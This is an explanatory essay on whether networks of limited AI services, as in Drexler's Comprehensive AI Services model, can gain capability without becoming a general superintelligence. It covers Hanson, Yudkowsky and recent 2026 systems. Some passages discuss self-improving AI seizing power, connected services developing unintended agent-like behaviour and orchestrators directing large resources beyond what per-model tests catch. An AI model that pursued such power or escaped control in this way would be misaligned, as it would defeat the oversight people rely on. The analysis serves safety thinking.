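# Can a network of limited, specialised AI services gain capability without becoming a general superintelligence?

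## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

A network of AI services is a set of AI components that each do one bounded job and pass results to one another. For example, one component might look things up, another try out options, and another check for mistakes, while a coordinating program assembles the answer. Companies and laboratories build such networks because they do better than a single AI model at some kinds of work. Some researchers expect the improvement to be limited to the abilities that the builders set out to improve, while others expect a large enough network to match people at nearly everything and perhaps surpass them.

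### A literature-and-lab assistant

A laboratory might ask an AI assistant for a water filter that removes salt without clogging. The request goes to an orchestrator, the component that splits a task, picks which services to call and combines their results. The orchestrator asks a retrieval service to search published papers on clogging, then starts forty searchers at once, each of which develops one candidate treatment into a design. A checker reviews every design. Stripped of its membrane chemistry, the problem is that a fine filter blocks as it works, and a transfer service looks for other fields where this happens, such as dairy processing or kidney dialysis. The orchestrator combines the results into a plan for an experiment, which people or robots then run.

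| Component | Receives | Returns | Leaves out | Ability it should raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval service | A question in words | Up to twenty passages, with sources | The rest of each paper | Recall of published results |
| Forty searchers | One candidate treatment each, and a fixed budget | A one-page design | Dead ends and abandoned variants | Number of options tried |
| Checker | A design, its calculations and citations | Pass or fail, with a reason | Any fault it has no test for | Share of errors caught |
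| Transfer service | The problem without its field's vocabulary | Methods that solved a similar problem elsewhere | Much of what made the method work there | Methods carried between fields |
| Orchestrator | The laboratory's request | One plan | Most of what the other components sent | None of its own |

The assistant is imaginary, but two systems from October 2026 come close to it. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that writes research proposals. Its orchestrator does little except keep the plan and pick which component runs next. One component looks for the weakness that existing solutions share, another searches other fields for mechanisms that dealt with a similar difficulty, and another writes the proposal. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes AI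 components that experimented on a diamond whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses. Several components proposed research questions in parallel, and another, acting as principal investigator, rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours. Others repeated the mathematics on a supercomputer, ran the instrument and carried documents back and forth. People assembled the apparatus and set its safety limits.

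Most of these components run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and produces a continuation. The same model can act as a searcher or a checker, depending on the instructions and documents in its context and on the tools, such as a search engine, that the surrounding program lets it call. Two copies of a model have the same training, but neither has access to the other's context unless something passes the text across. Liu and colleagues used one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, for all three specialist roles, and in the trained version gave each role a small set of additional weights.

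So the number of components in a network is a poor guide to how many abilities it has. Mansouri and colleagues started proposers in batches of ten, all on the same model, and showed none of them the others' work. Even so, 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals repeated a few ideas that the principal investigator kept rejecting. Forty searchers on one model may explore a much narrower range of ideas than forty researchers would.

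### Services and what joins them

The word "service" in this sense comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He means a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a summary of the report, Rohin Shah (2019) defined a service more tightly as one that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". The forum LessWrong uses the same wording and contrasts a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

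These bounds restrict a component's task but not its knowledge, and much confusion in this area comes from assuming that a limited service must know little. Drexler uses translation as an example. A superb translator of engineering texts needs to know a lot of engineering, yet it only turns one text into another. So the retrieval service in the filter assistant could run on the strongest model available and still be limited.

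An interface is the declared form of what passes between services, including what one may request from another, what is returned and what is not passed on. The middle columns of the table above are interfaces. In the system that Liu and colleagues built, a paper reader opens the full text of an article in its own context and returns only answers to the questions it received. This keeps long papers from overloading the other components, but any fact the questions don't cover is not passed on. In the diamond laboratory, the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer, and the principal investigator judged the experiment from written reports.

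Integration cost is everything that a network spends or loses in making its parts work together. It includes time, money and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), as well as losses that are harder to see, such as information dropped at a handoff and errors passed from one component to the next. If the retrieval service returns a wrong figure for the salt content of seawater, all forty designs will contain the mistake, and their agreement may make it look more credible.

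A verifier is a component that can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as a test suite that runs the code or a proof checker that accepts a proof only when every step follows. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, separates such checks from a model's own judgment. It cites ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed results when it acted as its own evaluator. The filter assistant's checker is a verifier when it recomputes a flow rate or looks up a citation, but not when it merely asks a language model whether the design seems sound.

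An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. The AI company Anthropic describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Each of the forty searchers is an agent by this definition, and each is also a service because it stops when its budget runs out. The dispute is about whether a network can turn into a different sort of agent, one with broad goals that outlast any one request.

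### General, and superintelligent

An axis is one measurable ability, such as recall of published results, that can improve while others stay the same. A bounded amplification is a gain only on the axes that a service was meant to improve. Testing for any gain requires a single-agent baseline, which is one model working alone with at least the same total budget as the network. If forty searchers are compared with one searcher that has a fortieth of their combined budget, any improvement may only reflect the larger budget.

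General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system wasn't built for. The idea goes back to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent must not be able to anticipate those environments fully, so a long list of rehearsed skills does not qualify. The formal measure averages performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. It is theoretical, and nobody can apply it directly to a real system. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth).

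General superintelligence is performance far above the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, does not meet this definition because it excels in only one domain, but a collective of millions of copies of a model can. Under either definition, a network could be general without being superintelligent, or superhuman in one domain without being general.

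### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that a network of services can grow more capable without becoming a general superintelligence may be making any of three conflicting claims.

The most modest claim is that bounded amplification holds as a general rule, meaning that composition raises capability only on named axes. For the filter assistant, this would be true if the laboratory found more of the relevant papers, tried more treatments, let fewer errors through and borrowed more methods, while the assistant did no better than the single-agent baseline at jobs outside its design, such as drafting a lease or learning an unfamiliar board game. Evidence usually covers only the gains. Liu and colleagues report that their trained network beat the strongest open-source rival by 14.0% on the same underlying model, mainly because its proposals were more novel. This looks like a rise on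 one axis, but they scored only research proposals, with that same model as the judge, so their figures don't show whether any unrelated ability changed.

Drexler makes the larger claim that composition can supply capability across nearly all tasks without a single goal-pursuing agent. The breadth comes from a service that develops new services. Suppose the laboratory asks the filter assistant for a lease. No component drafts leases, so the service-builder trains one or assembles it from existing parts, and from then on the network can draft leases. Drexler's claim would be true of the assistant if it could meet almost any request in this way while no part of it, and no combination of parts, pursued an aim that outlasted the request. For example, all work on filters would stop once the assistant had delivered the filter plan. Drexler calls such a collection general artificial intelligence,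 which is one reason people misread him. In his talk at EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" stands in for "general", and that he avoided the usual term because people take it to mean "AGI agent".

Another possible view is that the network is itself generally intelligent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe one version of this, which they call patchwork AGI, where general intelligence appears first in a group of agents, none of which is general alone. They give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator sends one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to run the trend analysis, and then writes the summary. On their account, the group can now do financial analysis, though no member can. Someone who believes in bounded amplification could fully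 accept that example, since it concerns a single domain. For general intelligence, Tomašev and colleagues therefore require the network to routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains.

For the filter assistant, that would mean handling the lease, the board game and many other surprises by recombining its existing services, without anyone adding a part for each. A high score on such surprises would not by itself show that Drexler was wrong, because his services model also predicts broad success. Deciding that would require knowing where the breadth came from and who set the goals. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hires people for narrow jobs, in what they call a weaker sense, provided that the network itself sets the objectives and coordinates the work.

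### "Not automatically" and "never"

Bounded amplification has a weaker and a stronger version, which writers often confuse. The weaker version, "not automatically general", means that connecting services is not enough to produce generality. A single network that gains capability without becoming general proves it, and the filter assistant is such a network if it improves only on its intended axes. Even a spelling checker connected to a calculator satisfies this version, so it is interesting only when the connected services are strong.

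The "never general" claim covers every possible network of limited services, including ones with far better orchestrators than anyone has built. No number of failed tests can establish it, so its defender needs to show in principle that some limit on the parts remains however they are combined. A single general network of such services would refute it. Drexler makes a weaker claim, that combinations of services could implement a unitary AGI but need not.

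An experiment can show only that a particular network, with a given set of services and a given budget, falls short on the tasks tested. That finding may not hold later. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a smarter orchestrator could produce a sudden jump in capability using the agents already in place, and that there may be no clear moment when a network becomes generally intelligent.

Anyone who says that a network is general also needs to define the claim. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker fixes the family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, the measure of performance and the budget. The proof relies on the fact that one system can pass under one mix of tasks and fail under another. For example, the filter assistant may easily pass if the tasks are questions about published chemistry, but fail if they involve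 leases and board games.

Defenders of these claims and critics who think limited services are either too weak to matter or already general disagree on four questions. What does each function add, and do forty searchers find better treatments or the same treatment forty times? Does the extra work of integration cancel the gain as the network grows? Can the whole network do something that none of its components can? How could anyone measure generality in a network whose parts and orchestrator may change between tests?

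## The case that specialised functions improve particular abilities and no more

The argument for bounded amplification has five steps:

1. Each service improves one axis, or a few closely related ones.
2. An improvement in one service helps the rest of the network only through an interface.
3. Every interface has a cost, so part of the improvement gets lost on the way.
4. A task that no declared interface covers gets no help.
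5. The network's abilities therefore rise unevenly, and the network as a whole stays limited.

Suppose the laboratory buys a better search index for its filter assistant. The retrieval service now finds more published results, but the searchers benefit only from the passages it sends them, not from the full papers. The assistant gets no better at handling a request for a lease, because a chemistry index holds no leases and the checker has no test for one.

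The conclusion depends most on the claim that each service improves only one ability. Overhead reduces the size of a gain but does not determine which abilities improve. The claim that some tasks are left uncovered adds little by itself, because an interface that accepts any question in words will accept a request for a lease. The quality of that lease depends on whether the service behind the interface can do more than its own job. If the laboratory replaces the language model on which every component runs, retrieval, search and checking all improve, and so does lease-drafting. A defender can fairly answer that a new model is not a new service, but the argument then depends on a much broader claim, that no service could ever do what the new model does and improve everything at once.

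### Thousands of modules

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for that claim in a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Bostrom took seriously a scenario in which one AI project starts small and improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson objected that "intelligence" is only a name for doing many mental tasks well, and that a system with wide abilities "probably needs thousands of good modules", meaning parts that each do a particular job. Software tends to break outside the setting its programmers had in mind, so a lot of innovation consists of rebuilding old modules for slightly different settings. He concluded that "there's no one place to improve it".

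People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which looks like evidence of a single underlying ability, the common factor psychologists call g. Hanson answered that separate modules would produce the same pattern if each task used many of them. If every task draws equally on 100 modules, and the modules vary independently from person to person, scores on two tasks that share 40 modules will correlate at 0.4 even though nobody has any general ability. If one of those modules improves by ten points, each task that uses it improves by a tenth of a point. Hanson's view therefore allows a module to help many tasks a little, which is a weaker claim than that it helps only one.

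Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a longer list of reasons from one of Hanson's books. Hanson compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where many good details matter more than the overall plan. He adds that in sixty years of AI research, the choice of high-level design has made only a modest difference. A reader objected that the works Hanson cites don't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

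Hanson himself expected machines to become better than people at nearly every mental task, and he counted adding modules as part of that progress. He doubted only that one project could do it quickly. He thought machines would take at least a century to get there, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Progress since then has been much faster and has come on many tasks at once. By 2026 the same general-purpose models were writing software, proving theorems and answering medical questions. If each of those abilities had needed its own long series of inventions, they should have arrived more slowly and further apart.

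### Why specialists might stay special

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make a more recent case for using separate AI systems for unrelated tasks, such as predicting protein structures and folding laundry. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no search or learning method beats every other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. They add that a system with finite resources does better by concentrating them on a few tasks than by spreading them over many. Training one model on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", where the tasks compete for the model's capacity and its performance falls.

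The theorem is weaker support than it looks because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about have a great deal of structure that a single method might exploit. Negative transfer is better evidence because it occurs on real tasks, but Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share an underlying structure. Their goal is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they would judge it by how fast it learns. So they reject the conclusion drawn from specialisation in the bounded-amplification argument.

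The proposal closest to a network of services comes from a Princeton paper, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026). It proposes "domain-specific superintelligence", which means superhuman depth in one field. Each specialist would be a small language model trained on carefully chosen material from its field, together with an explicit map of that field, such as a knowledge graph (a list of facts in the form "this drug treats that disease"). An orchestrator would divide questions among the specialists, for example by sending the legal part of a question about a collapsed bridge to one and the engineering part to another. Builders could swap specialists in and out.

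Their main evidence is medical. One team turned a medical knowledge graph into about 24,000 exercises, each requiring a chain of reasoning across several facts, and used them to train an existing language model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On 3,675 questions across 15 areas of medicine, the trained model beat larger general ones. In a second experiment, two of the Princeton authors trained a 14-billion-parameter model on chains of one to three facts. It could then answer questions that needed four or five, and on the hardest it outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much larger general models. These results are good evidence that specialised training can greatly improve one ability, but poor evidence that it leaves other abilities unchanged, since the questions were all medical. The 32-billion-parameter model was also a general one before its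 medical training, so its specialist skill builds on broad abilities it already had.

The limit is clearer in game-playing and theorem-proving systems. Belova and colleagues note that AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, doesn't work outside its domain. Its developers had to turn mathematics into an environment with definite moves and an automatic test of success, and few everyday tasks have either.

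If specialised services stay specialised, whether combining them produces something broad depends on how much of their abilities they can share through their interfaces. Stuart Armstrong gave a toy example in his 2014 LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He scores an AI from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three scores to get its power. An AI with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, as does one with scores of 5, 100 and 5. If they shared their abilities fully, the pair would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes that they combine badly and score 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone.

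He made the numbers up, so they show only that specialists could combine badly. He also described the opposite possibility, that a network of specialists might make a good generalist, and called it his usual picture of how AI becomes dangerous. In the comments, one reader said that a good method already exists for combining the predictions of several experts. Someone objected that the hard part is combining different fields, and the first commenter answered that this is a problem only in practice, not in principle. In practice, though, someone planning a voyage like Columbus's must weigh time spent courting royal patrons against time spent inspecting the ships, and an expert in only one of these can't decide alone how to divide the time.

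Another argument is that networks may become very powerful without gaining a new kind of intelligence. On this view, superintelligence is ordinary thinking with better equipment: more speed, a larger memory, and many copies that share what they learn. In the same way, a crane can lift more than a person, but both are lifting. The services in the filter assistant fit this description well, since retrieval works as a larger memory and the forty searchers as extra workers. But general superintelligence is defined by performance, and ordinary thinking could meet that standard with good enough equipment in enough fields. The argument is therefore about what to call such a system, and doesn't show any limit on what it can do.

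### Whether intelligence has a compact core

This case assumes that no single method underlies ability in every field. The LessWrong essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two possibilities. If intelligence is compact, one efficient method works across real-world problems, and getting better at prediction in one field helps in the others. If it is an ensemble, general ability comes from many narrow methods and some way of choosing among them or making new ones, so getting better in one field leaves the others largely unchanged.

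The essay tentatively favours the ensemble view, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to tell objects apart. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The brain therefore looks like a collection of special-purpose machinery. But in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests a more general ability to learn.

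Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson on these questions for years, argues for something nearer the compact view. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) points out that evolution produced human intelligence through mutation, recombination and selection, without foresight, so the method needed to design a human-level mind can't be very sophisticated. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain structure, so the last stage in the evolution of human intelligence was probably short. But evolution had many tries, 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> organisms by Yudkowsky's estimate, and a simple process can build a complicated thing, so the human brain might still consist of thousands of modules.

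He found further support in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he noted that earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero replaced both with a single network that learned by playing against itself, and it was superhuman after three days. Hanson replied that this added one more simple, general tool to an existing stock. The program could also play only Go, so a general learning method can still produce narrow abilities.

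Language models are a harder case for Hanson. Commenting on Yudkowsky's 2017 post, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power, had beaten many specialised programs without special training for each task. One method, applied to one large body of text, raised many abilities at once. Later training on a single field doesn't bring the same broad gains. Belova and colleagues warn that it can improve reasoning within that field but damage the model's ability to adapt to others.

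A reply to the LessWrong essay describes a third possibility that fits this mixed evidence. A system might need a special-purpose process for each kind of task but be able to build those processes as it goes. The essay's author accepted this as a form of the ensemble view, and added that a better builder would learn new fields faster without becoming more accurate in every field it already knew. The conclusion about networks differs in each case:

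| How general ability works | What one improvement can lift | What happens to the bounded-amplification argument |
|---|---|---|
| One compact method handles every task | Every task, if the improvement is to that method | It fails, because one component could lift the whole network |
| A general learner builds a specialist for each kind of task | The speed of learning anything new | It holds for the specialists and fails for the learner |
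| A fixed set of specialists covers known tasks | Only tasks that use the improved specialist | It holds until someone adds a specialist |

A reader of Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias said this was where he and Hanson disagreed. He wrote that if there is a simple core and a general trick for applying it, improving either would improve all the modules together. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* raises the more specific question of whether an AI that becomes much better at programming also improves at physics and psychology, or whether those abilities lag far behind. For a network of services, the answer matters most if one of the services writes software.

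### A network that stays as it is

The five steps describe a network with a given set of services and interfaces. They don't limit how strong any one ability can become or how many services a network can contain. Once a network can add services to itself, as Drexler's would, it may become able to do tasks outside its declared interfaces, so the argument doesn't show what the network will be able to do later.

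Belova and colleagues accept that as the library of specialists grows to cover every field, the whole may become "indistinguishable from general intelligence", although they also think that such a library would make a single general intelligence unnecessary. They recommend building systems that learn from their own experience and improve themselves. They leave open how to design an orchestrator that can judge how hard a question is and send each part to the right specialist without needing general intelligence itself.

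## The case that services can supply general capability without a general agent

Drexler expects a network that can build its own missing services to become general, and even superintelligent. In the usual picture of AGI, one system learns, plans, acts and improves itself, whereas in his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many systems divide that work. Drexler writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. He therefore has to show that general ability can be spread across many parts, and that those parts need not merge into an agent with its own goals.

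### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The mathematician I. J. Good's 1966 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine", like most definitions of superintelligence since, describes competence, meaning that the machine outdoes people at every intellectual task. These definitions don't require the machine to learn as it works, though readers tend to assume it must. Drexler imagines a brilliant engineer who takes a drug that stops her forming long-term memories. She would learn nothing more, but she could still solve hard problems.

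This separation is ordinary practice in AI. Developers train a model and release it as fixed software, which they can test beforehand and which need not change with use. The training method may be very general, but each system trained with it has limited time, data and computing power. A developer could use the same method to train one system to translate and another to design chips, and neither would gain the other's skill.

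### Covering the space of tasks

A network with thousands of specialists has to send each request to the right one. Drexler pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. A broad service covers a large region, and a gap between tiles represents tasks that no service can yet do. The network finds the request's position in this space and calls the nearest suitable service.

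Neural networks already do something similar when they turn an image, a sentence or a product into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates and places similar items near each other. Drexler suggests training a single embedding space for both requests and services. It would record the kind of task, its subject, the output wanted and limits such as how quickly the answer must arrive. To show that such a space can be searched quickly, he cites a method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million entries in milliseconds, which the Chinese company Alibaba uses to recommend products.

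When no existing service can handle a request, the network falls back on slower and more expensive ones. A metalearning system, which has learned how to train new models efficiently, may be able to produce the missing service. If it can't, the request goes to services that do AI research and can look for new model designs, training methods and data. Suppose someone asks the filter assistant about an unfamiliar polymer. Training a specialist might take an afternoon, while developing a service that drafts leases reliably might take weeks, but the network can eventually cover both tasks.

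Routing is harder when a request doesn't fall within a single region. A plan for a water filter involves chemistry, pumping costs and safety, so some component must split it up. Drexler argues that high-level services employ lower-level ones, as firms do, and that managing a chemical plant requires only a little of its chemists' and accountants' knowledge. He also points to a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small expert networks chosen from thousands. The experts came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning them roles. But the system's developers trained the manager and the experts together, so the result is weak evidence that separately built services would work together equally well.

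### Improvement without a part that improves itself

Drexler argues that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate AI research, because AI research consists of human tasks. These tasks include designing training methods, building tests, searching for better model designs and laying out chips. They are only loosely connected, and none requires universal competence. In his 2018 talk, Drexler described telling a senior person at DeepMind that AI would take over the choice of training settings. The person replied that this needed human judgment, and Drexler asked, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind later published a method that chose the settings better than people did.

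In this kind of development, better tools help to make better tools, but no tool has to rewrite itself. A development service gathers data from many copies of a product, trains an improved version, tests it and releases it. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars. A fleet of a thousand cars collects driving experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and every car can receive the resulting update, so a car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't compete.

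He also argues that in stories where a self-improving AI seizes power, the AI becomes good at AI development before it becomes good at seizing power. Its developers could use that skill at the earlier stage to speed up ordinary research, with separate components they can inspect. This is a good argument that a self-improving agent is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that nobody will build one, and it assumes the developers recognise the earlier stage when they reach it.

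Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes a different step. He agrees that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but argues that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence across all domains. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. This would be a difficulty for CAIS because a service-builder needs some way to tell whether a new service works. It can compare a translation with a human one immediately, but a flaw in a lease may not show up until the tenant and landlord go to court. A network might therefore improve quickly where results are easy to score and slowly elsewhere, which would leave it well short of comprehensive.

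### Agents as products

CAIS includes many agents, and Drexler counts a self-driving car as one. In his model, the network makes agents for particular jobs, as it makes other products, but doesn't depend on any of them for its progress. He sees little practical reason to want a self-modifying general agent, since customers want a journey, a proof or a spacecraft design, and can get each from a service.

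He also argues that strong optimisation narrows what a system does. If developers reward a component for finishing a bounded task well and with little computing, any computing it spends on something else counts against it. He writes that such components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument holds for translation, where the job ends with the text, but it offers no protection when the job is open-ended, such as making as much money as possible.

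Drexler expects dangerous agents to remain possible, because a network that can build any service can also build an unsafe agent. CAIS would therefore make AGI easier to create, and he thinks people probably will create it "unless actively prevented". He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He hopes powerful services will arrive before general agents, so that people can use them for security and to help control such agents.

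### What language models changed

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he reviewed it section by section. He concluded that the abstract model still fitted well, although the technology was very different from anything he had expected.

| Argument in 2019 | His view in 2023 | Effect on the argument |
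|---|---|---|
| AI can separate learning from competence | Language models learn a great deal from text without acting at all | Stronger |
| AI can improve AI without any system modifying itself | Language models now produce training data and feedback for other language models | Supported, though research had not yet begun to speed itself up strongly |
| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | One general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers then adapt it to a role | Holds for the services but not for the systems behind them |
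| A general agent is more complex to build than a set of services | A single system can hold broad abilities | Much weaker, though not refuted |
| General agents offer little extra value | They may be easier to reach than he had thought, and someone will probably build them | He keeps the claim about value but expects the agents anyway |
| A system of services need not act as one goal-seeking agent | Still true in principle, but a language model can readily play a character with dangerous aims | Less reassuring |
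| A network can match each task to the nearest service | Fairly stable patterns of delegation are closer to current systems | Revised |

The third and fourth rows matter most here. In 2018 Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea. He asked what the reward would be for a system that had to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task. Predicting the next word turned out to be a single task that teaches a model a lot of chemistry and Greek, but not how to control a tennis-playing robot.

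Drexler answered that a general model makes specialisation easier, because developers can turn it into a translator or a medical adviser with instructions and some further training. Unlike a program that can only translate, a general model working as a translator is limited by its instructions, tools and budget, and could draft a lease if instructed differently. Drexler's definition of a service allows this, but it means he cannot support his case by arguing that every component has only one skill.

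Drexler also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models. He thought they would come to work, for users, much like general agents that do what people intend. They would differ internally, in how developers build the parts and how easily people can monitor, direct and upgrade them.

### One large model or ten thousand small ones

Drexler's June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* gives an economic reason to use a network even if one model can do a great deal. He describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialised fields, each with its own core and subfields. A single model that held all of it would have to be enormous, and training costs rise much faster than model size.

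The calculation starts from two assumptions. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. For efficient training, developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore doubles both numbers and quadruples the cost, so cost grows with the square of size. A model one-tenth as large costs one-hundredth as much to train. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could pay for any of these:

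| Models trained | Total parameters | Training text for each model | Training text for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model of 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| 100 models of 50 billion | 5 trillion | 1/10 of a unit | 10 units |
| 10,000 models of 5 billion | 50 trillion | 1/100 of a unit | 100 units |

Drexler concludes that the smaller models would together have 10 to 100 times the information capacity and produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar in use. The calculations are correct if the assumptions hold. He notes that the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a model for each token, cuts the cost by a constant factor without changing how that cost grows.

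Drexler doesn't derive the last column, but it follows from the same assumptions and shows a serious problem for the larger fleets. Suppose the big model trains on 10 trillion tokens. Each of the 10,000 small ones then needs 100 billion. If a scientific paper contains about 10,000 tokens, that is ten million papers for every specialty, far more than exist on a topic as narrow as clogged filters. The specialists could all train on the same general text, but then much of their extra capacity would hold duplicate knowledge.

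Drexler points out that fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of specialised material, avoids much of this cost. But a hundred fine-tuned copies of one general model are mostly the same model, so fine-tuning produces specialists cheaply without delivering the tenfold or hundredfold gain in capacity.

The comparison also leaves out the orchestrator, the large model that Drexler still wants to direct the small ones. Suppose the orchestrator has 500 billion parameters and its developers use the same amount of computing again to train a hundred specialists of 50 billion each. With that total, they could instead have trained a single model of about 707 billion parameters (500 billion times the square root of two). On computing alone, the network still looks better, with 5.5 trillion parameters in all. But the single model can combine information about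 membranes and pumps without passing messages, and parameter counts don't measure how much that is worth.

Drexler himself names two other difficulties. The first is that creating a good specialist model takes people who know the field, can select its data and can recognise a bad answer. They mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train models. Large general models have been the easier route because, in his words, "capital proves cheaper than time, knowledge, and human coordination". The second is coordination, which means choosing specialists, keeping track of context and managing the flow of work.

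He thinks AI will reduce both, for instance by guiding cardiologists as they build a cardiology model, and by taking over orchestration. His evidence for fast adoption includes a paragraph of industry figures that an AI model wrote from another AI system's research report. He tells readers not to cite those figures as facts, so his forecast rests mainly on his reading of the trend.

It also matters whether small models can use what a larger one tells them. Drexler says they can handle tasks that larger models define and delegate, and his examples of strong small models include ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. The Princeton group's medical models also did well against much larger ones. These are good signs that a small model can master a field, but delegation requires other abilities too, such as following a long brief on an unfamiliar problem or noticing that the orchestrator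 has misunderstood the chemistry. A direct test would be to give models with 5, 50 and 500 billion parameters the same briefs, include some facts that contradict common knowledge, and count how often each model used those facts correctly.

### Biomni and the general coordinator

Drexler's main example of a composed system is Biomni, from a Stanford research group. A language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain their own language or vision models. An AI agent helped the researchers assemble the collection. Drexler describes the system's abilities as far beyond those of any part.

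Biomni is a good example of orchestration but not of the training-cost argument, because its central model is surrounded mostly by conventional software and stored data, not by many small models trained on the budget for a large one. It is also limited to biomedicine, so it fits the bounded-amplification view as well as it fits Drexler's. An agent helped assemble it, which is closer to Drexler's larger claim, since a comprehensive network would have to extend itself. He also cites NovelSeek, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in which several agents develop new training methods and model designs for particular scientific tasks. He would like the abbreviation RSI, which usually stands for recursive self-improvement, to mean "Recursive Systems Improvement".

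In both systems, Drexler sees generality becoming another specialised role. The large model specialises in understanding requests, holding context and reasoning at a high level, while smaller components supply depth and volume. He compares the large model to the main contractor on an aircraft, which coordinates the suppliers that make the parts. He argues that an orchestrator needs to know what to ask for but doesn't need to know everything. Its developers could remove some subjects from its training data and control its access to services that cover them.

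The filter assistant's orchestrator, for example, would need to know enough to ask whether a membrane coating is poisonous, but not how to make one. Drexler doesn't estimate how much general understanding this takes, and the critics Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Nate Soares raise the concern that services good enough for the job would already be general. Drexler's own division of labour gives the broadest understanding to a single component, but he denies that this component needs lasting goals of its own. He also warns that an orchestrator "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities", a danger that tests of each model on its own would miss.

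### Bounded roles in 2026

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of 27 articles published by mid-January 2026, Drexler relies much less on specialised models. He describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". Developers can freeze a model, copy it and use the copies in thousands of different roles. The limits come from how people organise the work. Each component has a defined task and budget, some components compete with or criticise others, and people choose among the plans they receive.

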